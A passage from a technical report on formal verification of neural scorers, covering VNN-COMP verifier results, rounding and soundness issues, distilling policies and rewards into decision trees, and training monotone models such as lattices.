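Unit splitting is complete, meaning that it eventually gives an answer, because a ReLU network becomes linear once the solver has fixed every unit as active or at zero. A unit with a smooth curve, such as tanh, never becomes linear however often the solver splits its range. Linear bounds still work for such units, and tools also use them on small transformers, but splitting is no longer guaranteed to give an answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool PyRAT as complete only for ReLU-based networks.

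### Why undecided units are expensive

A complete method may still take longer than anyone can wait. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for everything else in the class. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. (Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is why Wurm calls verification co-NP-complete.)

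Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not-b or c", holds. If true is 1 and false is 0, the number of true parts in this clause is t = a + (1 − b) + c, and the unit ReLU(1 − t) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all of these quantities zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

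Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems built on this idea. The set contains 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Each puzzle is turned into a network with one hidden layer. Because the organisers know the right answers in advance, they can also use the set to check verifiers for bugs.

In practice, the amount of computation depends on how many units are undecided, meaning that their input is positive at some points in the region and negative at others. Only undecided units can double the number of cases the solver has to check. In the worked example, if x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.5, both units are decided and the solver has only one case to check.

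Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how many undecided units they have. If a unit's input z always lies between 0.1 and 1, the unit outputs z. The expression 0.5 + ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z) also equals z, but contains two undecided units. The tool Relusplitter rewrites networks to make decided units undecided, and the competition uses the results as harder versions of old problems.

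A solver has fewer cases to check when the scorer has few inputs. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a line, or along a plane or its equivalent if there are more than two inputs. Fifty lines cut a square into at most 1,276 pieces, so a scorer with two inputs and one layer of 50 units has at most 1,276 cases to check, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ or so combinations of unit states. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes FastBATLLNN, a tool that goes through such pieces for networks with a special structure called a two-level lattice. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of units, as long as the number of inputs is fixed. This is one reason proofs suit scorers with a few named inputs. The puzzle networks above become hard to verify as the number of inputs grows.

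Results are mixed for networks with thousands of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. A network's width alone does not predict how often the tool times out. On two classifiers that differed only in width, it timed out on 6.6% of properties for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one, but for another such pair, trained to resist larger changes to the image, both rates were about 1.3%.

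### What current tools can solve

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the participants, and 9 extended ones. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, the extended track had 6 benchmarks, and 13 tools took part.

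The table lists all seven tools ranked in 2025 and two notable newcomers. Shares are out of the 3,373 regular instances. Wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply one.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Solved in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Solved in 2026 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 1 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
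| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 3 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 4 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 | 5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 | 6 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 | 11 | 1,378 (41%) | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 | 12 | 559 (17%) | 2 |

Rankings do not exactly match the number of instances solved, because every benchmark carries equal weight and wrong answers lose points. In both years the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck uses the same approach, but its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

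SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, tries linear bounds once, and gives up instead of splitting if the bounds are too loose. In the competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, against the winner's 1,982. Simple methods can therefore refute many false properties, but most of the proofs in the competition needed further steps such as splitting.

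The 94% may not match a verifier's success rate on a developer's own properties. The participants choose which benchmarks count, and teams may tune their tools to them. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks removed properties that a basic method could already prove, which makes the remaining ones harder than average. The ranking is also an incomplete guide to choosing a tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the top verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for instance, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not. Running several tools on the same property can therefore be worthwhile.

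The largest network, with 138 million parameters, classifies images, and the properties concern small changes to a particular image, in some cases to a single pixel. Its size is therefore also a poor guide to what size is feasible for proofs over a whole input set. A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems is a better guide. Its networks must satisfy their conditions at every state in a bounded space, and they have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

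Some of the benchmarks use networks that closely resemble learned scorers. One contains networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The properties to verify include monotonicity around a given reading and output ranges for given input ranges. Another contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, where a broader query should never get a lower estimate than a narrower one.

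Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no way to refer to the same network twice, so anyone who wanted to verify a property that compares two inputs had to build two copies of the network into a single larger one. The new version of the language removes this limit, and the 2026 extended track included 50 monotonicity instances that refer to the same network twice. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended ranking.

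### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most of these methods reason about real numbers, but the deployed scorer rounds, which can break a property that holds with little or no margin. In the worked example, suppose an engineer's version of the network adds 1 to each input before subtracting the second from the first. In real arithmetic, the result is the same, since (x₁ + 1) − (x₂ + 1) = x₁ − x₂, and the proof of s ≤ x₁ + x₂ still holds.

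In single precision, with x₁ = 0.00000007 and x₂ = 0, x₁ + 1 rounds to about 1.00000012, so the computed score is 0.00000012. This exceeds x₁ + x₂, which violates the proved property. The violation is tiny, so the looser bound s ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 would still hold.

When the competition's organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, checked counterexamples in 2025, they found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to a millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers across all tools from 62 to 495, mostly for SobolBox, and swapped NNV and nnenum in the ranking.

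Tolerance can lead a judge to accept a counterexample to a true property. In the worked example, s ≤ 1 is true and s equals 1 at the corner (1, 0), so a judge who allowed a slack of a millionth would accept that corner as a counterexample. One tool could then submit a valid proof while another submitted an accepted counterexample. The 2026 rules avoid this contradiction. Ladner and colleagues require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

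Rounding errors inside the verifier can also make it report a false property as proved. For example, a bound that should be 1.00000001 may come out as 1. Verifiers usually prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they don't make this claim for GPUs, which the fastest tools use.

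Ordinary software errors can also produce false proofs. After the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that a rival, Marabou, was unsound on one benchmark. Brix and colleagues trace this to Gurobi, the optimiser that Marabou called, which could report no counterexample where one was expected. SobolBox is unsound by design, because it samples the input set and may report the property as proved if it finds no violation.

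Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "proved" can't be checked that way. One partial safeguard is to test solvers on networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find. In the 2025 version of one such benchmark, every property was false, so any claim of a proof probably meant a bug. A stronger safeguard is to have the solver output a proof that a small separate program can check. For s ≤ x₁ + x₂, the proof would consist of the two cases and the inequality that settles each. The competition's organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal but do not yet require them.

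## How is a scorer distilled into a tree, and how much performance is lost?

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is income at least 40?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval for each feature, and they all get the same output. This makes a single tree easy to verify, because a program can check a property by going through the boxes and their outputs. To verify a neural network, a solver has to work out where the network's behaviour changes.

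The loan scorer s, which uses income, debt and age, can serve as a teacher. The student tree below has four leaves and ignores age. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and its score is the midpoint of the range of s over that box, which minimizes the worst error there.

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Range of s in the box | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 40 | under 20 | 29 to 64 | 46.5 |
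| B | under 40 | 20 or more | 29 to 58 | 43.5 |
| C | 40 or more | under 30 | 50 to 100 | 75 |
| D | 40 or more | 30 or more | 44 to 91 | 67.5 |

The last column proves that the student's score stays between 43.5 and 75. To check monotonicity in income, a program compares every pair of leaves that two applicants could occupy while differing only in income. There are three such pairs (A and C, B and C, B and D), and the score rises with income in each. A and D are not compared because they share no level of debt. The student also passes the test for debt, which compares A with B and C with D. Even a tree with 1,024 leaves has only 523,776 pairs, which a computer can check in seconds.

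A local robustness check measures the distance from an applicant to the nearest leaf with a different decision. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 is in leaf C. If the lender approves scores of 60 or more, the nearest refusals start just below an income of 40, so the student tree approves every applicant less than 10 units away from her.

### Why sums of trees are hard again

Many accurate tree models add up or average the outputs of many trees, so the score depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, but the solver has to determine which. Adding up the highest leaf value from each tree gives a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. For example, if one tree peaks at incomes above 60 and another at incomes below 30,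 no applicant can get both maximums. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness when it bounds the units of a neural network separately.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how fast the cost grows. They trained random forests, which combine the outputs of trees fitted to random samples of the data, with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. A mixed-integer solver then searched for small changes to test inputs that would alter the forest's answer. Solving time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, in both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. If time were simply proportional to the number of trees, the saving would always be about tenfold. (Boosted trees trained under monotonicity constraints avoid the search for that one property,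 because a sum of monotone trees is monotone.)

Another way to combine trees is to use only one of them for each input. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) selects the tree with a linear rule. The rule can draw slanted boundaries, which a single tree has to approximate with steps. In a grid world where the right move depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on, a single tree needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while the combined model needed 3 for both. Verification still took longer with more trees. Proving a safety property of a cart-pole controller took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

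### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for distilling a policy into a single tree. The teacher is a neural network that already performs the task well, together with its Q function.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, explain why the most direct approach, fitting a tree to records of what the teacher does, can fail. A single mistake can take the tree to a state that the teacher never visited, where the records contain no examples to follow and more mistakes result. Suppose the loss at each step is at most 1 and the tree chooses wrongly in a share p of the states that the teacher visits. Over T steps, its total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²p. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%,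 that is 40. If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would average at most 0.2.

VIPER therefore also trains the student on states that the student itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes, and record each state with the action that the teacher takes in it.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly, and fit a tree to it with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
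3. Run the new tree, ask the teacher what it would have done in each state that the tree visits, and add these states and answers to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

The chance of drawing a state in step 2 is proportional to

w(x) = V(x) − min Q(x, a)

where V(x) is the value of state x if the teacher continues as usual, and the minimum is over all actions a. Suppose that in one cart-pole state, pushing left is worth 100 and pushing right 99. The weight is 1, since either push will do. In another state the pole is about to fall, and the values are 100 and 5. The weight is 95, so VIPER draws the second state 95 times as often. If the teacher has no Q function, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action.

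Bastani and colleagues construct an example to show why counting disagreements between student and teacher is not enough. An agent has T time steps to walk along a corridor. The teacher goes left, then moves down at the right moment to collect a reward of T. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only one state but misses the turn and earns nothing, while a student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a reward only slightly below T at the other end.

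The weighting also leads to smaller trees. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while an otherwise similar method that weighted all disagreements equally needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and the other method needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a version of the method whose training loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so for trees the method is a heuristic and the student's performance has to be measured. Li and colleagues add that VIPER's weight depends only on the worst action. If three actions have the values 100, 99 and 5, VIPER treats choosing the second as just as bad as choosing the third. Their method, Dpic, gives each action its own penalty when it chooses how to split the tree, here 1 for the second action and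 95 for the third.

### What the cart-pole and Pong proofs cover

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to do this while moving the cart to the right. They then used VIPER to reduce the network to a tree with one question and two leaves, which still earned the maximum reward of 200. Z3, a general-purpose satisfiability solver, took 1.5 seconds to prove that for every starting state in a small box, the pole stays within a set angle.

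The proof covers the first 10 time steps of a 200-step task and replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Vasic and colleagues used the same two simplifications.

Stability is a stronger property that requires the system to settle at its goal from any nearby starting state. The extracted tree and its neural teacher both earned full reward, which only required keeping the pole up, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues had to start again with a teacher from classical control theory that was guaranteed to be stable. The resulting tree had three nodes, with a linear formula instead of a constant at each leaf. Using a more accurate polynomial approximation of the motion than before, they proved that the tree was stable from every state within 0.03 of the goal on each input.

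A simplified version of Pong is the best example of what a proof can add. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and, like its teacher, earned the maximum reward. The goal was to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is always heading upwards again within 40 steps, which implies that the player never loses. The ball and paddle move linearly within each leaf, so Z3 could check all 40 steps as a set of linear constraints.

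Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree to send those states to a safer action. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem without changing the tree. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Distillation had introduced the fault, and ordinary play had not revealed it. The original network did not fail on this input, but nobody proved that it was free of faults on other inputs.

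For the real Atari game, the researchers had no equations for the ball's motion, so they could not verify that the controller never loses. They checked only local robustness, at five randomly chosen states. Verifying the 769-node tree took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, it was analysing a separately trained network, and current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex.

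All of these results concern a policy. VIPER uses Q-values to decide which states matter, then discards them. A state with the values 100 and 99 and a state with the values 100 and 5 can both fall in a leaf marked "left", and the tree doesn't show how much worse "right" would have been. Because such a tree outputs no score, output bounds and monotonicity of the score are undefined for it.

A developer who wants to verify scores can instead fit a regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers, to the Q-values. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value. Li and colleagues describe this as the main alternative to copying actions. Decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches can rejoin, can also represent scores, as the compressed networks for aircraft collision avoidance do.

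### Rewards learned as trees from human comparisons

A reward model can also be a tree from the start. There is then no teacher network, so any proof about the tree applies directly to the reward the agent optimises.

Bewley and Lecue (2022) developed an early method of this kind in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. People see two recorded runs of an agent and say which is better. The algorithm uses these answers to estimate an overall score for each run, which it divides evenly among the run's time steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these per-step scores over all the time steps that fall in its box. Suppose two runs last ten steps each and have overall scores of 10 and 2, or 1 and 0.2 per step. If the better run spends eight steps in a leaf and the worse one spends two, the leaf's reward is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.84.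 The algorithm splits leaves where the per-step scores vary most, then prunes the tree to balance its size against how well it predicts the comparisons.

The method needed about 600 comparisons per task, which take a person roughly an hour. When a program answered the comparisons using a known reward, agents trained on the tree did as well as an agent trained directly on that reward in two simulated tasks (a pendulum and a robot car), and slightly worse in two others (a lunar lander and a maze with lava). When 62 people answered instead, the pendulum and lander agents came close to these results, but the car and maze agents failed.

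For example, the car's tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, so most successful runs in the data happened to stay in that corridor, and the algorithm wrongly treated staying there as a cause of success.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) tested an improved version of the algorithm on three aircraft-handling tasks with 1,000 comparisons each, all answered by a program. It chooses the split that corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted comparisons, instead of the one that most reduces variance. The table gives the median loss over ten repeats. A loss of 0% means matching an agent with access to the true reward, and 100% means doing no better than random actions.

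| Task | Neural reward | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, old splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The trees had around 20 leaves, so these losses are modest for models that a person can read in full. The gap was largest for the task whose true reward was a simple linear function, which a tree can only approximate with steps. Real human comparisons might give different results, although performance did not fall much until about 20% of the program's answers were wrong.

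In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) made the questions in the tree soft, so that each sends an input left with some probability. The reward is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. This lets gradient descent train the whole tree at once on the Bradley-Terry formula, even when the input is an image. After training, the developer can keep the average or use only the most probable leaf.

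In their cart-pole experiment, the true reward required the pole to be upright and the cart to be within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training runs the pole nearly always fell before the cart got that far, so the comparisons contained little information about position. From ordinary starting positions, an agent trained on the tree's most probable leaf scored a perfect 200, and one trained on a neural reward averaged 156. When the cart started near the edge of the permitted track, the tree agent averaged 8 and the neural agent 21, against 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. Both learned rewards had the same fault, but the researchers could see it in the tree before training any agent, because almost all of the tree's questions were about the pole's angle.

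Reading the reward from a single leaf lowered performance more as the tasks grew harder. On a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, agents reached 97.3% of the best possible return with the averaged output and 92.9% with the single leaf, compared with 97.7% with a neural reward. On the Atari game Beam Rider, agents earned 95 points with the best averaged tree, 64 with the best single-leaf tree and 255 with the neural reward (means of the middle half of the results).

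Only the single-leaf output has a finite list of values that verification can check. Even then, the input regions that lead to each leaf are not boxes, because each question depends on a weighted combination of many inputs.

None of these three studies formally proved a property of a reward tree. Bewley and colleagues use the word "verification" for a person reading the tree and comparing it with the intended reward. A formal check would have been a small extra step for trees whose questions each test a single input. The 17-leaf tree that Bewley and colleagues analysed for the chase task, for example, has only 136 pairs of leaves to compare. In one of Bewley and Lecue's successful maze runs, the food was where both coordinates were at least 8, and the highest-reward leaf began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically. The point (7.97, 8.2) is in that leaf but outside the food region, so it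 is a counterexample to the specification "only the food earns the highest reward".

A formal check requires someone to specify the property first. Kalra and Brown could spot the missing cart position without a specification. Given the specification "no reward beyond 2.4 units", a verifier could also have found the fault, even in a tree too large for a person to read.

### How much performance a tree loses now

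In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled trained networks for ten standard control tasks into decision trees. They used each network to generate a large set of states and actions, then fitted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves to that set. The table gives the average reward per episode and its spread. Higher is better, even when the numbers are negative.

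| Task | Tree | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
| MountainCar | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| LunarLander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
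| Walker2d | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

On most of the simpler tasks, the tree does about as well as its teacher. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the policy coordinates the joints of a simulated running or walking body, the trees keep 56% and 46% of the teacher's reward, and the Walker2d tree is also much less consistent. Average reward can hide a loss of consistency. On CartPole, the tree loses only 2% of the reward, but the teacher's spread of 0 means that it never failed, while the tree sometimes did.

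Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably explains the two large gaps. An older result fits this explanation. Bastani and colleagues distilled a half-cheetah controller into a tree with 9,757 nodes (4,879 leaves), and the tree earned a reward of 4,014, 4% less than its teacher's 4,189. But that teacher earned less than half as much as the one in the 2026 study, and a better controller may be harder to copy.

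Larger trees do not always perform better. Vasic and colleagues found that VIPER's trees stopped improving at a depth of 8 on CartPole, 20 on LunarLander and 30 on Pong. On LunarLander, their model with slanted boundaries reached a reward above 260, while the best single tree reached about 215. Both beat their teacher's 191, as does the tree in the table. However, Vasic and colleagues selected the best of many trained students, which favours lucky results.

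Ringer and Tokic then tried to make the trees small enough to read. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes, reruns the policy, and keeps the change if the reward has not fallen too far. For the continuous LunarLander task, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 654 reduced the reward from 237 to 219. The reward was 164 at 126 leaves but 206 at 32 leaves, which is 78% of the teacher's. These rewards have spreads of around 90 to 160 points, so small differences between them mean little.

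Pruning by visits makes sense for readability and average reward, but it is risky for safety because it could remove a branch that handles a rare emergency, which gets few visits and contributes little to the average. The pruned tree is also a new model that needs its own proof. Ringer and Tokic measured performance and size but did not verify any properties.

### What a proof about the student says about the teacher

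Suppose a developer proves something about a student but deploys the teacher. Let f be the teacher's score and h the student's, and suppose that they differ by at most ε on every input in the set X:

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

Upper and lower bounds then weaken by ε, so h(x) ≤ U becomes f(x) ≤ U + ε.

An ordering involves two scores, and the errors can point in opposite directions. If the student gives x a lead of m over y, the teacher may score x lower by ε and y higher by ε, so

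f(x) − f(y) ≥ h(x) − h(y) − 2ε = m − 2ε

The teacher is guaranteed to give the same ordering only if m is greater than 2ε. The same calculation applies to two actions in the same state if the bound ε holds for each action's Q-value.

Monotonicity is an ordering with a lead that may be zero. If x′ has a higher income than x and the same debt and age, the student's monotonicity gives h(x′) ≥ h(x), and therefore

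f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 2ε

Extra income can lower the teacher's score, but never by more than 2ε, however large the increase. The stability bound loosens by the same amount, from c to c + 2ε. A Lipschitz bound does not carry over to the teacher, because the teacher's score can change by up to 2ε over an arbitrarily short distance.

In the four-leaf loan example, the largest error is in leaf C, where the student always gives 75 and the teacher gives anything from 50 to 100, so ε = 25. The student's upper bound of 75 becomes 100 for the teacher, which happens to be the teacher's exact maximum. The other properties become useless. The student is monotone in debt, but this guarantees only that more debt never raises the teacher's score by more than 50 points. The teacher is not monotone in debt, because of the mistaken term in its formula. Distillation has removed this fault from the student, so a verifier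 that checks only the student will not find it. The student's approvals are also more robust than the teacher's. It approves everyone less than 10 units from the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, while the teacher refuses someone 5 units away.

More leaves would reduce ε, but trees with constant leaves need a great many. For example, a teacher might add up six inputs, each between 0 and 1. The smallest constant-leaf tree that matches it everywhere to within 0.06, which is 1% of its range, divides each input into 50 intervals and has 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, leaves. A tree with a linear formula at each leaf needs only one leaf for this teacher, but would need more for a curved function.

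Developers usually report fidelity measured on samples, which does not provide ε. Even if the scores match closely on a thousand random samples, they may differ by any amount on a small share of inputs, and an optimiser may find those inputs. An average error is even weaker evidence. Samples from the teacher's own runs also omit the states that only a student's mistakes would reach.

For distilled policies, fidelity often refers to actions rather than scores. Vasic and colleagues define it as the percentage of the time the student takes the same action as its teacher. Their best VIPER tree for CartPole had 97% fidelity and earned full reward. But a student can agree with its teacher in all but one state and still earn nothing, as the student that always goes left does in the corridor example.

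To obtain a valid ε, a verifier has to bound the teacher's output inside each of the student's leaves. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, this means proving 1,024 statements of the form "on this box, the teacher's score stays within ε of this number". These are output-bound properties of the teacher, and a ReLU network tends to have fewer undecided units in a smaller box. The work can be worthwhile if the developer wants to check many properties later, since each new one requires only a pass through the tree. For a single property, it is usually simpler to run the verifier on the teacher directly. If the teacher is too large for the verifier, neither approach works.

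## How can a scorer be trained so that a property always holds, and what does that cost?

A designer can build the property she needs into a scorer during training, instead of distilling a scorer she has already trained. Most research on this approach concerns monotonicity, and reported accuracy losses range from zero to about 13 percentage points.

### Lattice models

A lattice model is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. The smallest useful one has two inputs between 0 and 1 and stores a score for each corner of the square:

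| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Elsewhere, the score is a weighted average of the corners:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.4·x₁(1 − x₂) + 0.3·(1 − x₁)x₂ + 1.0·x₁x₂

At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the four weights are 0.14, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.24, and the score is 0.482.

The slope of f with respect to x₁ is 0.4(1 − x₂) + 0.7x₂. Here 0.4 is the difference between the corners on the row x₂ = 0 (0.4 − 0), and 0.7 is the difference on the row x₂ = 1 (1.0 − 0.3). The slope is a weighted average of these differences, so it is positive everywhere if both are positive. The same argument applies to x₂, where the differences are 0.3 and 0.6. Four comparisons between corners therefore prove that the score is monotone in both inputs. The corners also show that the score stays between 0 and 1, their lowest and highest values, and that its Lipschitz constant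 is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) proves that these comparisons are sufficient and necessary for any number of inputs. They are necessary because the score at a corner is the stored entry, so a failed comparison is a counterexample. If the last entry were 0.35 instead of 1.0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 with x₁ = 1 would lower the score from 0.4 to 0.35.

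Each comparison is a linear inequality between two parameters. Training can therefore minimise the usual error subject to these inequalities, and the problem stays convex if the loss is convex. Gupta and colleagues also learn a one-dimensional curve for each input, which rescales the input before it enters the table. This makes the model more flexible but the training problem non-convex.

The difficulty is the number of comparisons. A table with D inputs has 2^D corners, and monotonicity requires 2^(D−1) comparisons for one input, or D·2^(D−1) for all of them. That is 4 for two inputs, 524,288 for the 16 inputs of the largest case study by Gupta and colleagues, and about 10.5 million for twenty. Computing a score is much easier. Simplex interpolation sorts the inputs by size and averages only D + 1 corners, and it evaluated a twenty-input table in two microseconds. The same comparisons guarantee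 monotonicity under this method.

Deep lattice networks avoid the growth by chaining small tables. For example, twenty inputs can go into five tables of four inputs each, whose outputs go into a sixth table. Each four-input table needs 4 × 2³ = 32 comparisons and the last one needs 5 × 2⁴ = 80, for a total of 240. If every table is monotone, so is the whole network, because raising an input can't lower its table's output, and raising that output can't lower the final score. The drawback is that inputs in different tables interact only through the tables' outputs. Designers can add more tables with overlapping inputs, but *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) notes that deep lattice networks need many parameters to perform well.

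### Networks with non-negative weights

A neural network is monotone in every input if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. If an input should lower the score, the designer reverses its sign first. This guarantee requires no solver and holds for any number of inputs.

Requiring non-negative weights in a ReLU network excludes many monotone functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and sums with non-negative weights preserve convexity. The whole network is therefore convex, so a lender could not use it to make extra income count for less when an applicant already earns a lot.

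*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives the square root as an example. No such network N, however many units or layers it has, can stay within 1/8 of √x for all x between 0 and 1. If it did, N(0) would be below 1/8 and N(1) below 9/8. N is convex, so it never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and N(1/4) would be below (3/4)(1/8) + (1/4)(9/8) = 3/8. But the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so the error there would exceed 1/8.

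Threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise, remove this limit. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of threshold units with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as one likes. An earlier construction needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. But the four-layer network can be very large. For a function with Lipschitz constant 1 (in ordinary straight-line distance) and an error of at most 0.1, their formula gives 800 units for two inputs and about 39 million for five.

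For some monotone functions, requiring non-negative weights makes a much larger network unavoidable. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that there is a monotone function of d inputs for which any threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least exp(d^α) units to keep its error below 1/2 everywhere, where α is a positive constant. This is a very weak accuracy requirement, since the function's values lie between 0 and 1. An unrestricted threshold network can approximate the same function to any fixed accuracy with a number of units that grows only polynomially in d.

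The proof builds on a result about logic circuits. Éva Tardos found a monotone function that small circuits can compute if they include NOT gates, but that requires exponentially many gates if the circuit has only AND and OR. Negative weights in a network act like NOT gates. They allow intermediate values that fall as an input rises, which can shorten the computation of a score that only rises. Theorists chose Tardos's function to make the proof work, and there is no evidence that credit or spam scores resemble it.

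### Certifying a network after training

The size result does not apply to an unrestricted network that happens to be monotone. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. It has a negative weight, but its slope is 1 up to x = 0.5 and 0.6 from there on, so it is monotone with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues train networks without restrictions on the weights and then use a solver to prove that they are monotone.

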